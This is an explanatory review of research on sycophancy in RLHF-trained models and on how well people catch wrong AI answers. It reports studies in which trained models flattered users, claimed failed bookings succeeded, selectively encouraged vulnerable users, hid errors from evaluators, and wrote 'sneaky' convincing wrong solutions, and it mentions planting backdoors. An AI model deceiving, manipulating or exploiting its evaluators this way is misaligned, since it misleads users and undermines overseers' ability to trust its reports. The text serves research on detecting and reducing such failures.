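Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons between responses that Anthropic had collected to train its models. GPT-4 labelled the responses for 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. Truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

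The researchers then wrote 266 prompts in which a user stated a misconception. They compared a false response that agreed with the user to a bare correction and to a correction with reasons. The reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic model, scored the false response higher than the bare correction 95% of the time, partly because only the false response gave reasons. When the correction also gave reasons, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the false response still scored higher 45% of the time.

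Crowdworkers compared only the false response and the correction that gave reasons. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so they made mistakes because they had difficulty telling a good argument from a bad one, rather than because they wanted their own views confirmed. The researchers deliberately made the test severe by generating 4,096 false responses to each prompt and using a reward model to pick the best.

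Selecting responses with a reward model does not always increase sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 ordinary responses, two forms of sycophancy declined. Some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic before that stage, so human approval is only one possible source of the behaviour.

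A more recent paper from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), found that people have a fairly weak preference for responses that agree with them. It used a language model to rate how far each response agreed with the user in Anthropic's comparisons and two other datasets. In Anthropic's data, people preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries.

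Much of this preference was harmless, because people often chose agreement when the user was right. But on moral and interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid, the gap rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while it was −2.3 in Community Alignment. Whether a reward model learns to favour unwarranted agreement evidently depends on who votes and on what questions. Wen and colleagues trained their general reward model on Chatbot Arena votes.

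### How does approval from users differ from annotators' ratings?

Annotators provide most training data. Developers pay them to compare responses according to instructions, and they usually have no personal stake in the answer. Users rate answers to their own questions with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, often because they are pleased or annoyed. They may want to hear that their plan is good, and they usually rate the answer before they know how the plan turned out.

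Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model generally knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general, whereas a conversation with a user contains clues about that user's opinions and weaknesses. This difference is less clear when annotators chat with the model themselves, as some of Anthropic's did.

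In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it flatter users, confirm their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

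Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. The company went ahead because other tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the model. The same kind of approval had helped to train it.

This evidence comes from a widely used product, but OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no measurements. Several changes happened at once, so the effect of the thumbs-up reward alone is unknown. The problem was mainly flattery and bad advice, and nobody reported whether people accepted more factual errors.

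Williams and colleagues isolated the effect of user approval by training models directly on ratings from simulated users, which were other language models. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had ordinary safety training. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. The simulated users gave lower ratings when the model mentioned the error, and after training the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded.

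The researchers tried to prevent this by having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather. In another setting, users discussed temptations such as drug use with a chatbot therapist. When only 2% of them rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise these users and encourage them, while giving the others proper advice. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity hardly changed.

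The model's reasoning traces also changed, although it had not been trained on any traces. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's welfare. Someone who read the trace to check the advice would have found a sympathetic argument for it.

These experiments show that training can lead a model to find and exploit weaknesses in feedback. They don't show how common such weaknesses are among real users, because the researchers designed the simulated users to have them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and cite Wen's experiment as evidence that similar effects occur with real people.

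### Rating advice before knowing the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether delaying the rating would help. A chatbot advised a shopper, played by a language model, who needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. The chatbot saw a table of the products' features, but the shopper could learn about them only by asking. The language model playing the shopper also supplied the training feedback. In one version, it gave feedback straight after the purchase decision, as in ordinary RLHF. In the other, it first learned whether the product had the required feature.

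With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of shoppers' decisions fell. A shopper who bought nothing scored 0, one who bought an unsuitable product scored −1, and one who bought a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on the price. The average score eventually dropped below zero, so shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. With delayed feedback, both satisfaction and real value improved.

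The researchers then had 200 people shop with the help of one of the two trained chatbots.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on delayed feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People's first ratings of the two chatbots were similar, even though one gave much worse advice. The averages and their spread imply that roughly 47% to 52% of people bought an unsuitable product with the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, compared with 6% to 15% with the other.

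This is the best evidence outside Wen's study that training on approval can lead real people into error. But nobody used the chatbot from before training, so the experiment does not show how much of the harm the training caused. It also does not show that false claims became more convincing, because shoppers had no independent way to check a claim and may have believed both chatbots equally while one made more false claims.

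*Machine Bullshit* provides the missing comparison for the chatbot's claims. Using models from Liang's study, it reports how often a version of Llama 3 claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted:

| What the chatbot's table said | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

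In the last case, the chatbot had the correct information, but training on approval led it to contradict that information most of the time. This matters for the dispute over Wen's experiment, because the shortened stories there usually kept the model from determining the right answer.

The paper borrows its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech that shows no regard for the truth. Its index of such indifference is

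index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the probability that the model privately assigns to a statement and whether it claims that the statement is true. The researchers estimate this probability from the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. The index is 0 if the claims follow these estimates perfectly, and also if they always contradict them, as a consistent liar's would. It is 1 if the two are unrelated. RLHF raised it by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model had not become much more confused about the truth, but that its claims depended on the truth less.

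Some misleading statements may also have become more harmful. Statements that were literally true but misleading were associated with a loss of 0.49 in the value of the evaluator's decision before RLHF and 0.89 after. For claims without evidence, the loss hardly changed (0.58 before and 0.53 after). These are regression estimates, and the statements differed before and after training, so the estimates do not measure how convincing the same falsehood would have been from each version of the model.

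### What if evaluators see only part of what happened?

In the booking and shopping experiments, the model had information that the person rating it lacked. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this situation mathematically. Their evaluator sees some evidence of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whatever seems best given that belief. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF then favours the behaviour with the highest apparent value. For any behaviour, on average,

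apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

If training settles on a behaviour that is worse than the best available one, that behaviour must look at least as good to the evaluator, or training would not have favoured it. The equation then implies that, compared with the best behaviour, the evaluator overestimates its results more, underestimates them less, or both. Lang and colleagues call it "deceptive inflation" when a system makes its results look better than they are, and "overjustification" when it gives up some real value to make a good impression.

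An invented example, adapted from one of theirs, shows both. An assistant installs a program that works on half of all computers. A working program is worth 10 points, and a failed installation with a visible error is worth 0. If the assistant hides the error, the failure is worth −2, because the user discovers the problem later. The assistant can also print a long log that proves success, but reading it subtracts 1 point. When the evaluator sees no messages, she assumes an 80% chance that the program works and a 20% chance of a hidden error, so the result appears to be worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−2), or 7.6.

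| What happened | What the evaluator sees | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program works, no log | Nothing | 10 | 7.6 |
| The program works, long log | Proof of success | 9 | 9 |
| The installation fails, error shown | Error message | 0 | 0 |
| The installation fails, error hidden | Nothing | −2 | 7.6 |

The best assistant prints no log and shows errors, with an average true value of 5 and an average apparent value of 3.8. RLHF instead favours an assistant that prints the log after a success (overjustification) and hides the error after a failure (deceptive inflation). This raises the average apparent value to 8.3 but lowers the average true value to 3.5. If the evaluator accepts an installation whenever she thinks it probably worked, she goes from accepting none of the failed installations to accepting all of them.

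The result depends on her beliefs staying the same. Once she learned that silence now always meant a hidden failure, she would value it at −2, and the system would get more reward for showing the error than for hiding it. It would still gain by printing the log. Lang and colleagues note that an evaluator who knew exactly how the system behaved and reasoned perfectly would not be misled, but they consider this unrealistic.

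The theorem shows which kinds of failure to expect, but not how common or how large they will be. It assumes that training finds the behaviour with the highest apparent value, which real training may not do. The researchers show that developers who know what the evaluator saw and believed can sometimes correct for it. In other cases, the feedback does not contain enough information to recover what the evaluator wanted.

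### Did people accept more wrong answers after training?

Of these studies, only Wen's measured people's false acceptance rate before and after the model was trained. Hosking measured missed errors but did not train a model, and Sharma's crowdworkers judged responses that the researchers had prepared. Williams had no human participants. Liang had people use two trained chatbots but not the untrained one, and OpenAI published no such figures.

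The other findings still make Wen's result more plausible. People miss more errors when a text sounds confident, and reward models sometimes score a convincing falsehood above a true answer. Training on approval can also make false claims far more common, even when the model has the correct information. Liang's experiment shows that training on a language model's approval can produce advice that misleads people too. This was not certain in advance, because a language model may have weaknesses that people lack.

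But a chatbot making more false claims is different from people accepting false claims more often. To separate the two, researchers need arguments for the same wrong answer from before and after training, as in Wen's reading task. They could run such a test with Liang's chatbots if they also gave shoppers some way to check the claims.

### Do checkable rewards remove the incentive?

In mathematics and programming, developers can often reward correct answers directly. A wrong answer then gets no reward, however well the model defends it. Rewarding correctness worked better than rewarding approval in both Wen's and Kenton's experiments. But the tests used to assign the reward have to measure correctness well, and the two simple tests in Wen's programming task were not enough.

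Many questions, including most requests for advice, have no answer key. Developers can have a language model grade the answers against written criteria, but this may cause a similar problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues identified values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that were likely to make an automated judge favour sycophantic answers. Training a small model on criteria that emphasised these values led to about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than training on criteria that played them down. Emphasising randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it, so the effect depends on which values the criteria emphasise.

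A model may also receive several kinds of reward. OpenAI says it considers correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer when choosing rewards. Rewarding correctness can discourage wrong answers to questions that have an answer key, while rewarding approval still encourages pleasing answers to the rest. A reward that covers only the final answer also doesn't encourage explanations that help people notice when that answer is wrong.

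## What helps people reject wrong answers?

A remedy that only makes people more suspicious will also make them reject more right answers, so it matters how often people accept right answers as well as wrong ones. Several experiments report only one of these rates clearly. Time matters too, because an organisation that uses AI to save work is unlikely to keep a check that takes as long as the work itself.

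### Making people think first

Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgments. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested whether similar interruptions would reduce overreliance on AI in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. Participants chose both ingredients from lists of about ten.

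A simulated AI suggested ingredient swaps for meals. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different one. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so an attentive person could notice that one was missing.

Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. The results of these three designs did not differ significantly, and the table combines them. The rates for right suggestions are calculated from the paper's figures for all meals and for meals with wrong suggestions.

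| | Suggestion and explanation at once | Thinking first |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredient to remove: right suggestions accepted | 72% | 67% |
| Ingredient to remove: wrong suggestions accepted | 64% | 48% |
| Ingredient to remove: d′ | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Whole swap: right suggestions accepted | 46% | 41% |
| Whole swap: wrong suggestions accepted | 30% | 26% |
| Whole swap: d′ | 0.42 | 0.42 |

When people chose an ingredient, thinking first lowered false acceptance by 16 points (p = 0.003) and correct acceptance by about 5. It did not just lead some people to ignore the AI. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who picked the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, compared with 49% among people without AI. If ignoring the AI alone explained this rise, nearly half of the participants would have had to ignore it, and correct acceptance would have fallen to about 57%.

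When judging the whole swap, however, people became slightly less willing to accept any suggestion and no better at telling good ones from bad. The fall in false acceptance was not significant. One possible reason is that time to think helps only if people know something relevant to the answer. Most people can probably see that the AI has missed an ingredient without knowing which replacement best combines flavour and carbohydrate. Without AI, they found the best swap only 17% of the time.

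Participants also found the think-first designs more complex, and the more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. People who enjoy demanding thought gained more from these designs. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy on the whole swap rose from 2% to 11%, while the rise for other people, from 3% to 6%, was not significant.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is more critical of such procedures. It lists this experiment among those that reduced overreliance without improving appropriate reliance, meaning that people did not get better at following the AI when it was right and overruling it when it was wrong. It puts *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025), which evaluated interventions for users of language models, in the same group. People would show that pattern if they became less willing to accept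 the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. The description fits Buçinca's results for the whole swap, but it fits the results for the choice of ingredient less well.

### Matching the explanation to the user's trust

Slowing people down on every answer wastes time on the answers they would have judged correctly anyway. *Adjust for Trust*, by Srinivasan and Thomason, reports experiments in which the AI intervened only when the user's trust was unusually high or low. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, learned which answer was correct and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms.

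Trust predicted people's mistakes on the next problem. When doctors disagreed with the AI's wrong diagnosis, they switched to it 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if their trust was lower. When they disagreed with a correct diagnosis, they rejected it 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers therefore had the AI argue for its answer when trust was below 5 and give reasons to doubt its answer when trust was above 8. They tested each approach with 30 laypeople or 20 doctors per condition. When trust was high, the reasons for doubt reduced switching to wrong answers by 10% to 23%, depending on the task and on how well the AI's confidence matched its accuracy. The rates of switching to wrong answers and rejecting right ones, added together, fell by 19% to 36%, so in some of these settings people must have rejected fewer right answers too.

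Giving reasons for doubt on every problem worked less well. With an overconfident AI, people whose trust was high did worse than those who never saw such reasons. The researchers suggest that people read the reasons less closely when they always appear. A 10-second pause before the final decision also reduced overreliance when trust was high.

In a further test, the language model Llama 3.1 answered the science questions, with 30 people in each group:

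| | No adaptation | Explanations adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong answers, high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Rejected right answers, low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Final answers correct, high or low trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The first two rows show each measure only in cases where it was meant to help. The main danger is that someone who rightly distrusts the AI will read an argument for its wrong answer and accept that answer. The accuracy figure suggests that such losses did not cancel the gains, but it does not show how large the losses were.

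The reasons for doubt may also have worked partly as a warning. Llama answered each question ten times, and its most common answer became its advice. A counter-argument came from an attempt that reached a different answer, so people saw one only if Llama's answers had varied. But the confidence figure came from the same ten attempts, so it already indicated this.

All these figures leave out wrong answers that matched the person's own mistake. The method also depends on knowing how much the user trusts the AI. The researchers tried to infer trust from the interaction, but none of their methods reliably detected high or low trust. And participants learned the correct answer after every problem, which rarely happens when people need an AI's help.

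### Training a model to write solutions that people can check

Another approach is to change what the model writes. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models from the GPT-4 family to solve school arithmetic problems. They first rewarded a model only for correct final answers. It became very accurate but began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became almost unintelligible.

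Rewarding a model only for correctness can make its solutions harder to check. In one study, people who had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct became less accurate and slower as this training went on. According to OpenAI, where the researchers worked, people made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

The researchers then added a much smaller model, the verifier, to stand in for a human checker. In each round, they trained the verifier to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones. They then trained the solver to write both correct solutions that convinced the verifier (the "helpful" role) and wrong solutions that convinced it (the "sneaky" role). The next round's verifier trained on solutions from earlier rounds, including sneaky ones, so it learned to recognise the tricks in them.

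The solver wrote a batch of solutions to each problem, and each solution earned

reward = s × V′ if V′ is above 0, and −1 otherwise

where V′ is the verifier's score for the solution minus the average score in the batch. The sign s is +1 if the solution suits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and −1 if it does not. A wrong solution from the helpful solver therefore costs more the more convincing it is, whereas training on approval alone would reward it. A right solution that fails to convince the verifier also gets −1, which gives the helpful solver a reason to write clearly.

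In the main human test, 75 people made 15,983 judgments. They became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful solver's work from round to round. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as those from before this training, although the solver had become considerably more accurate. Each person saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so accepting everything would have scored only 50%. But the accuracy figures combine two kinds of error, accepting wrong solutions and rejecting right ones.

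The helpful solver remained less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". They suggest avoiding it by having one model solve the problem and another write the explanation. Kim and Lee (2026) take up this idea in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They train the solver for correctness first, then train a "translator" to put its solutions into a form that a weaker system can check.

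The method also depends on the verifier's size. It worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the solver's computing power. A verifier ten times smaller than that made training unstable. When the verifier was as large as the solver, it did not become harder to fool, and the solver's solutions were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better training settings would have helped.

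The sneaky solver, a by-product of the training, could do harm. Its early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones could be sound except for one wrong step, such as translating a sentence into the wrong equation. In a pilot, ten people became less accurate at judging sneaky solutions over the rounds. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue may have contributed. The training also needs problems with known answers, and the researchers tried it only on easy arithmetic.

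### Measuring whether an explanation exposes errors

Developers could select models for checkable explanations more easily if they had a standard way to measure them. In April 2026, Zhu and colleagues proposed "error verifiability", the degree to which an explanation enables a reader to judge whether the answer is correct. Raters first judge each answer without the explanation. This sorts the answers into four groups: right or wrong, and judged correctly or incorrectly. The score is the average share that raters judge correctly once they see the explanation:

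v = ¼ (w₀ + w₁ + r₀ + r₁)

Here w₀ is the share of wrong answers that raters catch with the explanation, among those they missed without it, and w₁ is the share they catch among those they had already caught. The terms r₀ and r₁ are the corresponding shares of right answers that raters accept. A rater who accepts every answer has w₀ = w₁ = 0 and r₀ = r₁ = 1, and so scores 0.5 however accurate the AI is.

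Most of the raters were small language models. To check whether the models could stand in for people, the researchers had 19 undergraduates judge answers to 40 competition mathematics problems. Agreement between the students and the models was moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without the solution and 80.9% with it. Each figure is based on about 150 judgments, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but the solutions evidently gave these students little help.

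Zhu and colleagues report that more accurate models tend to have lower verifiability. On school arithmetic, raters who had missed an error caught it after reading the explanation 47% of the time for OLMo 2, a small model, and 16% of the time for the much stronger Qwen3. But Qwen3 was wrong on only about 2% of the problems, and those were probably the hardest. The same doubt applies to their finding that training on preferences made errors harder to catch. For the small model Tulu 3.1, w₀ fell from 72% to 60% with this training, but accuracy rose from 66% to 82%, so many of the easier errors may have disappeared.

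Their tests of rewritten explanations avoid this problem because the answers stay the same. The table gives the range of changes in v across three small models.

| Change to the explanation | Competition mathematics | School arithmetic | Academic questions | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps | −0.010 to +0.030 | −0.047 to −0.017 | +0.002 to +0.037 | −0.014 to +0.022 |
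| Simpler wording | −0.017 to +0.020 | −0.080 to −0.058 | 0 to +0.043 | −0.011 to +0.026 |
| Doubts from comparison with other attempts | +0.024 to +0.061 | +0.027 to +0.083 | 0 to +0.036 | −0.069 to +0.007 |
| Notes from a fact-checking model | not tested | not tested | +0.045 to +0.086 | +0.026 to +0.069 |

Changing the style of an explanation did not consistently help, and on school arithmetic it made errors harder to judge. Comparing a solution with other attempts at the same problem helped in mathematics. A model looked for disagreements between the attempts and rewrote the explanation to point out doubtful steps. This did not work reliably on factual questions, perhaps because a factual claim can be false without conflicting with anything else in the text.

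For those questions, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each claim, and the rewritten explanation marked the claims that Sonnet judged false or could not verify. This helped all three models. The practical value is less clear, since someone with access to a stronger model could ask it the original question.

Making explanations sound uncertain when the model's own confidence was low did not help much. In most cases, the best policy was to add doubt to every explanation or to none, and the gain was usually below 0.02.

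In mathematics, comparison with other attempts helped raters reject wrong answers, but they also rejected a few more right ones. For Llama 3.1 on competition problems, it raised both w₀ and w₁ by 11 points and lowered r₀ by 5 points and r₁ by 2. Nobody tested these rewrites on people, who might ignore the notes or trust them too much.

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that evaluators found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's criticisms.

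### How the remedies compare

Two-sided explanations mainly made people less willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Compared with one-sided explanations, they increased d′, a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, by only 0.02 in Si's fact-checking experiment and 0.10 in Palod's experiment with exam problems. Replacing the explanation with Wikipedia passages increased d′ by 0.17, and adding links to a bare answer increased it by 0.48 in Kim's experiment. Thinking first increased d′ by 0.27 for the choice of ingredient but did not increase it for the whole ingredient swap.

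These differences are imprecise, and the tasks and comparison groups vary, so they don't give a firm ranking. But they suggest that people need something to check an answer against, which can come from their own knowledge, the system or a debate.

The table compares each remedy with the alternative in brackets. Arrows show the change in acceptance rates.

| Remedy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Time cost | Strength of evidence |
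|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking first, choice of ingredient (explanation at once) | 64% → 48% | 72% → 67% | 30 seconds per answer in the waiting design | Moderate: 199 people, but no clear gain on the whole swap |
| Explanations adapted to trust, Llama 3.1 (no adaptation) | 56% → 42% at high trust | 35% → 56% at low trust | Extra text at high or low trust | Limited: 30 people per group, disagreements only |
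| Training for checkable solutions (training for correctness alone) | Fewer judging errors overall, rates not separated | Not separated | Faster checking, but a less accurate solver | Moderate: many judgments, but only easy arithmetic |
| Doubts from comparison with other attempts, Llama 3.1 on competition mathematics (original solution) | Down 11 points | Down 2 to 5 points | Extra computing, reading time unknown | Weak for people: only language models as raters |
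| Notes from a fact-checking model (original explanation) | Better judgments overall | Not separated here | Extra computing, reading time unknown | Weak for people: only language models as raters |
| Two-sided explanation, fact-checking (one-sided) | 65% → 44% | 87% → 73% | More text to read | Limited: 16 people per group |
| Two-sided explanation, exam problems (one-sided) | 58% → 47% | 74% → 68% | More text to read | Weak: differences within chance |
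| Wikipedia passages, fact-checking (one-sided explanation) | 65% → 46% | 87% → 79% | 1.0 → 2.5 minutes per claim | Limited: 16 people per group, but a clear fall in false acceptance |
| Links to sources (answer only) | 78% → 68% | 67% → 73% | Time to open and read them | Moderate: 308 people, but unusually misleading questions |

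## What does this imply for checking systems more capable than their checkers?

In all of these experiments, the researchers already knew the right answers. As AI systems improve, people will increasingly have to judge answers they could not have found themselves and that nobody else has confirmed. Some plans for keeping advanced AI safe depend on people being able to do this, on the assumption that judging work is easier than producing it.

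### Is judging an answer easier than producing it?

Jan Leike, who then worked at OpenAI on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), defends this assumption in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He wants AI systems to do most alignment research while people concentrate on evaluating it. He thinks that in most fields, judging work is easier than doing it. Football spectators can tell who is winning, buyers can compare phones they could not build, and many mathematical problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check.

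Leike's example from research is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes perhaps 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Two separate committees still made the same decision on 77% of papers, which Leike considers very high. But if each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree on 62.5%. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, since a well-hidden flaw could mislead both.

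The mathematics study by Zhu and colleagues comes closer to measuring this. Three small language models judged 55% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer and had to respond at once. With the written solution, they judged 85% correctly. However, the researchers had chosen half of the problems because quick judgments of them were wrong, so some improvement was likely anyway. The models also reached 85% without the solution when they could reason briefly first.

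John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, rejects the idea that checking is generally easy. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he argues against Paul Christiano, whose view is similar to Leike's. Wentworth writes that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would usually find faults he had never noticed and would have paid to avoid. Because buyers don't know what to look for, manufacturers have little reason to fix such faults. He expects the same problem when we delegate research to AI, because we "don't even understand what we want or know what to pay attention to".

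Leike accepts that some products are hard to judge. Buyers of nutritional supplements, for example, would need laboratory equipment to find out what the pills contain. So he and Wentworth disagree mainly about how common such cases are, and neither has counted them. One person who replied to Wentworth's essay reports the opposite experience, that learning more about popular products mostly reveals good features.

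Wentworth's objection does not refute Leike's comparison either. Someone who can't see what is wrong with a refrigerator would probably have even more trouble building a better one. But we can't tell from the comparison how many errors a checker will miss. Reading a proof for an hour is much easier than spending a month writing it, but the reader may still miss 70% of the errors. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to write, though people can quickly see that it works. A visitor can see that the photographs load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely.

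### Why selection for approval makes checking harder

A checker who does well on honest work may do badly on work that someone has selected to get past the check. Suppose a checker catches 95% of wrong answers, so the false acceptance rate f is 5%. A system now writes k wrong answers to the same question and submits the one that the checker is most likely to accept. If the system can predict the checker perfectly and each answer has an independent chance of getting through, the false acceptance rate becomes

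f after selection = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If a checker catches 95% of errors, a wrong answer has a 5% chance of getting through on a single attempt. With 16 attempts, the number of arguments that Khan and colleagues chose from in their debate experiment, the chance that at least one gets through rises to 56% if the attempts are independent. The checker is as careful as before, but now sees mostly the errors that this kind of check misses. If the checker caught only 60% of errors, a wrong answer would almost always get through.

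Real systems cannot predict people perfectly, and training on approval works more gradually and doesn't require any intention to deceive. Training reinforces whatever people accepted, so errors they notice become rarer while errors they miss remain. A false acceptance rate measured before training may therefore underestimate the trained system's rate.

Leike expects that models will at some point learn to fool human evaluators. He also warns that work designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor, a hidden way to make the model misbehave. A reviewer who does not know this could read the training code and find nothing wrong. Leike still thinks imperfect measures of quality can be useful for a while before models learn in training to exploit them. In Kenton and colleagues'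 experiment with an AI judge, accuracy likewise rose before it fell.

### How accurate would the system have to be?

People who use AI answers mainly need to know how often an accepted answer is right. This is one minus the share of accepted answers that are wrong. With p for the system's accuracy, a for the correct acceptance rate and f for the false acceptance rate, it is

reliability = pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

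Dividing the accepted right answers by the accepted wrong ones gives a form that is easier to use:

odds that an accepted answer is right = p/(1 − p) × a/f

The odds that an accepted answer is right equal the system's own odds of being right multiplied by a/f, where a is the share of right answers people accept and f is the share of wrong answers they accept. If people accept right and wrong answers equally often, a/f is 1 and the check adds nothing. For 95% of accepted answers to be right, the odds after checking must be 19 to 1. The table shows how accurate the system must be to reach that level if people accept 85% of its right answers.

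| False acceptance rate | Accuracy needed for 95% reliability | Accuracy needed for 99% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 81.7% | 95.9% |
| 40% | 89.9% | 97.9% |
| 70% | 94.0% | 98.8% |
| 85% | 95.0% | 99.0% |

If f, the share of wrong answers that people accept, rises from 40% to 70%, a system that was right about 90% of the time has to be right 94% of the time to keep accepted answers equally reliable. Out of 1,000 answers, people would accept about 40 wrong ones in either case, but they would catch 60 errors from the less accurate system and only 18 from the more accurate one.

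Gains in accuracy can outweigh gains in persuasiveness, because f cannot exceed 100%. If f rose from 40% to 100% and a stayed the same, the system's odds of being right would have to grow by a factor of 2.5 to keep accepted answers as reliable as before. A system that was right 80% of the time would have to be right 91% of the time. In the audit of the RLHF experiment, training with the full stories raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. That would have been enough to make accepted answers more reliable even if people had started to accept every wrong one.

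However, rarer errors may be harder to catch. Suppose a mistake costs the checker $10, and checking an answer takes $0.80 of effort and catches half of the errors. By the effort account, checking is worthwhile only if more than 16% of answers are wrong. Suppose also that the checker knows the system's accuracy and never rejects a right answer. If the system is right 83% of the time, the checker would check its answers, and 91% of the accepted answers would be right. If the system improved to 85%, the checker would stop checking and accept everything, so only 85% of the accepted answers would be right. The system would have to reach 91% accuracy to make up for the loss of checking.

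An organisation could test this prediction by adding known errors to the work that people check. Leike similarly suggests making some responses deliberately worse to measure how well people evaluate them. Planting errors regularly would also give people a reason to keep checking, though planted errors might be easier to spot than the system's own.

Developers cannot measure p, a or f on questions that nobody can answer independently. They have to measure them on questions with known answers and hope the figures also hold for harder ones.

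The formula also counts every wrong answer equally, so it can mislead if a system's errors are chosen for their effect. Suppose a system writes 10,000 programs, 99% of them correct, and people accept 85% of the correct ones and 40% of the faulty ones. They accept 8,415 correct programs and 40 faulty ones, so reliability is 99.5%. If one of those 40 gives an attacker control of a hospital's computers, that figure is a poor measure of the danger. Someone planting such an error would also put it where reviewers rarely look, so its chance of being accepted could be far above 40%.

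### How persuasive are current systems?

AI systems can already persuade people better than human experts can, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated their agreement again.

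The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political subject did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1). Most of the debaters later practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but this did not make them significantly more persuasive.

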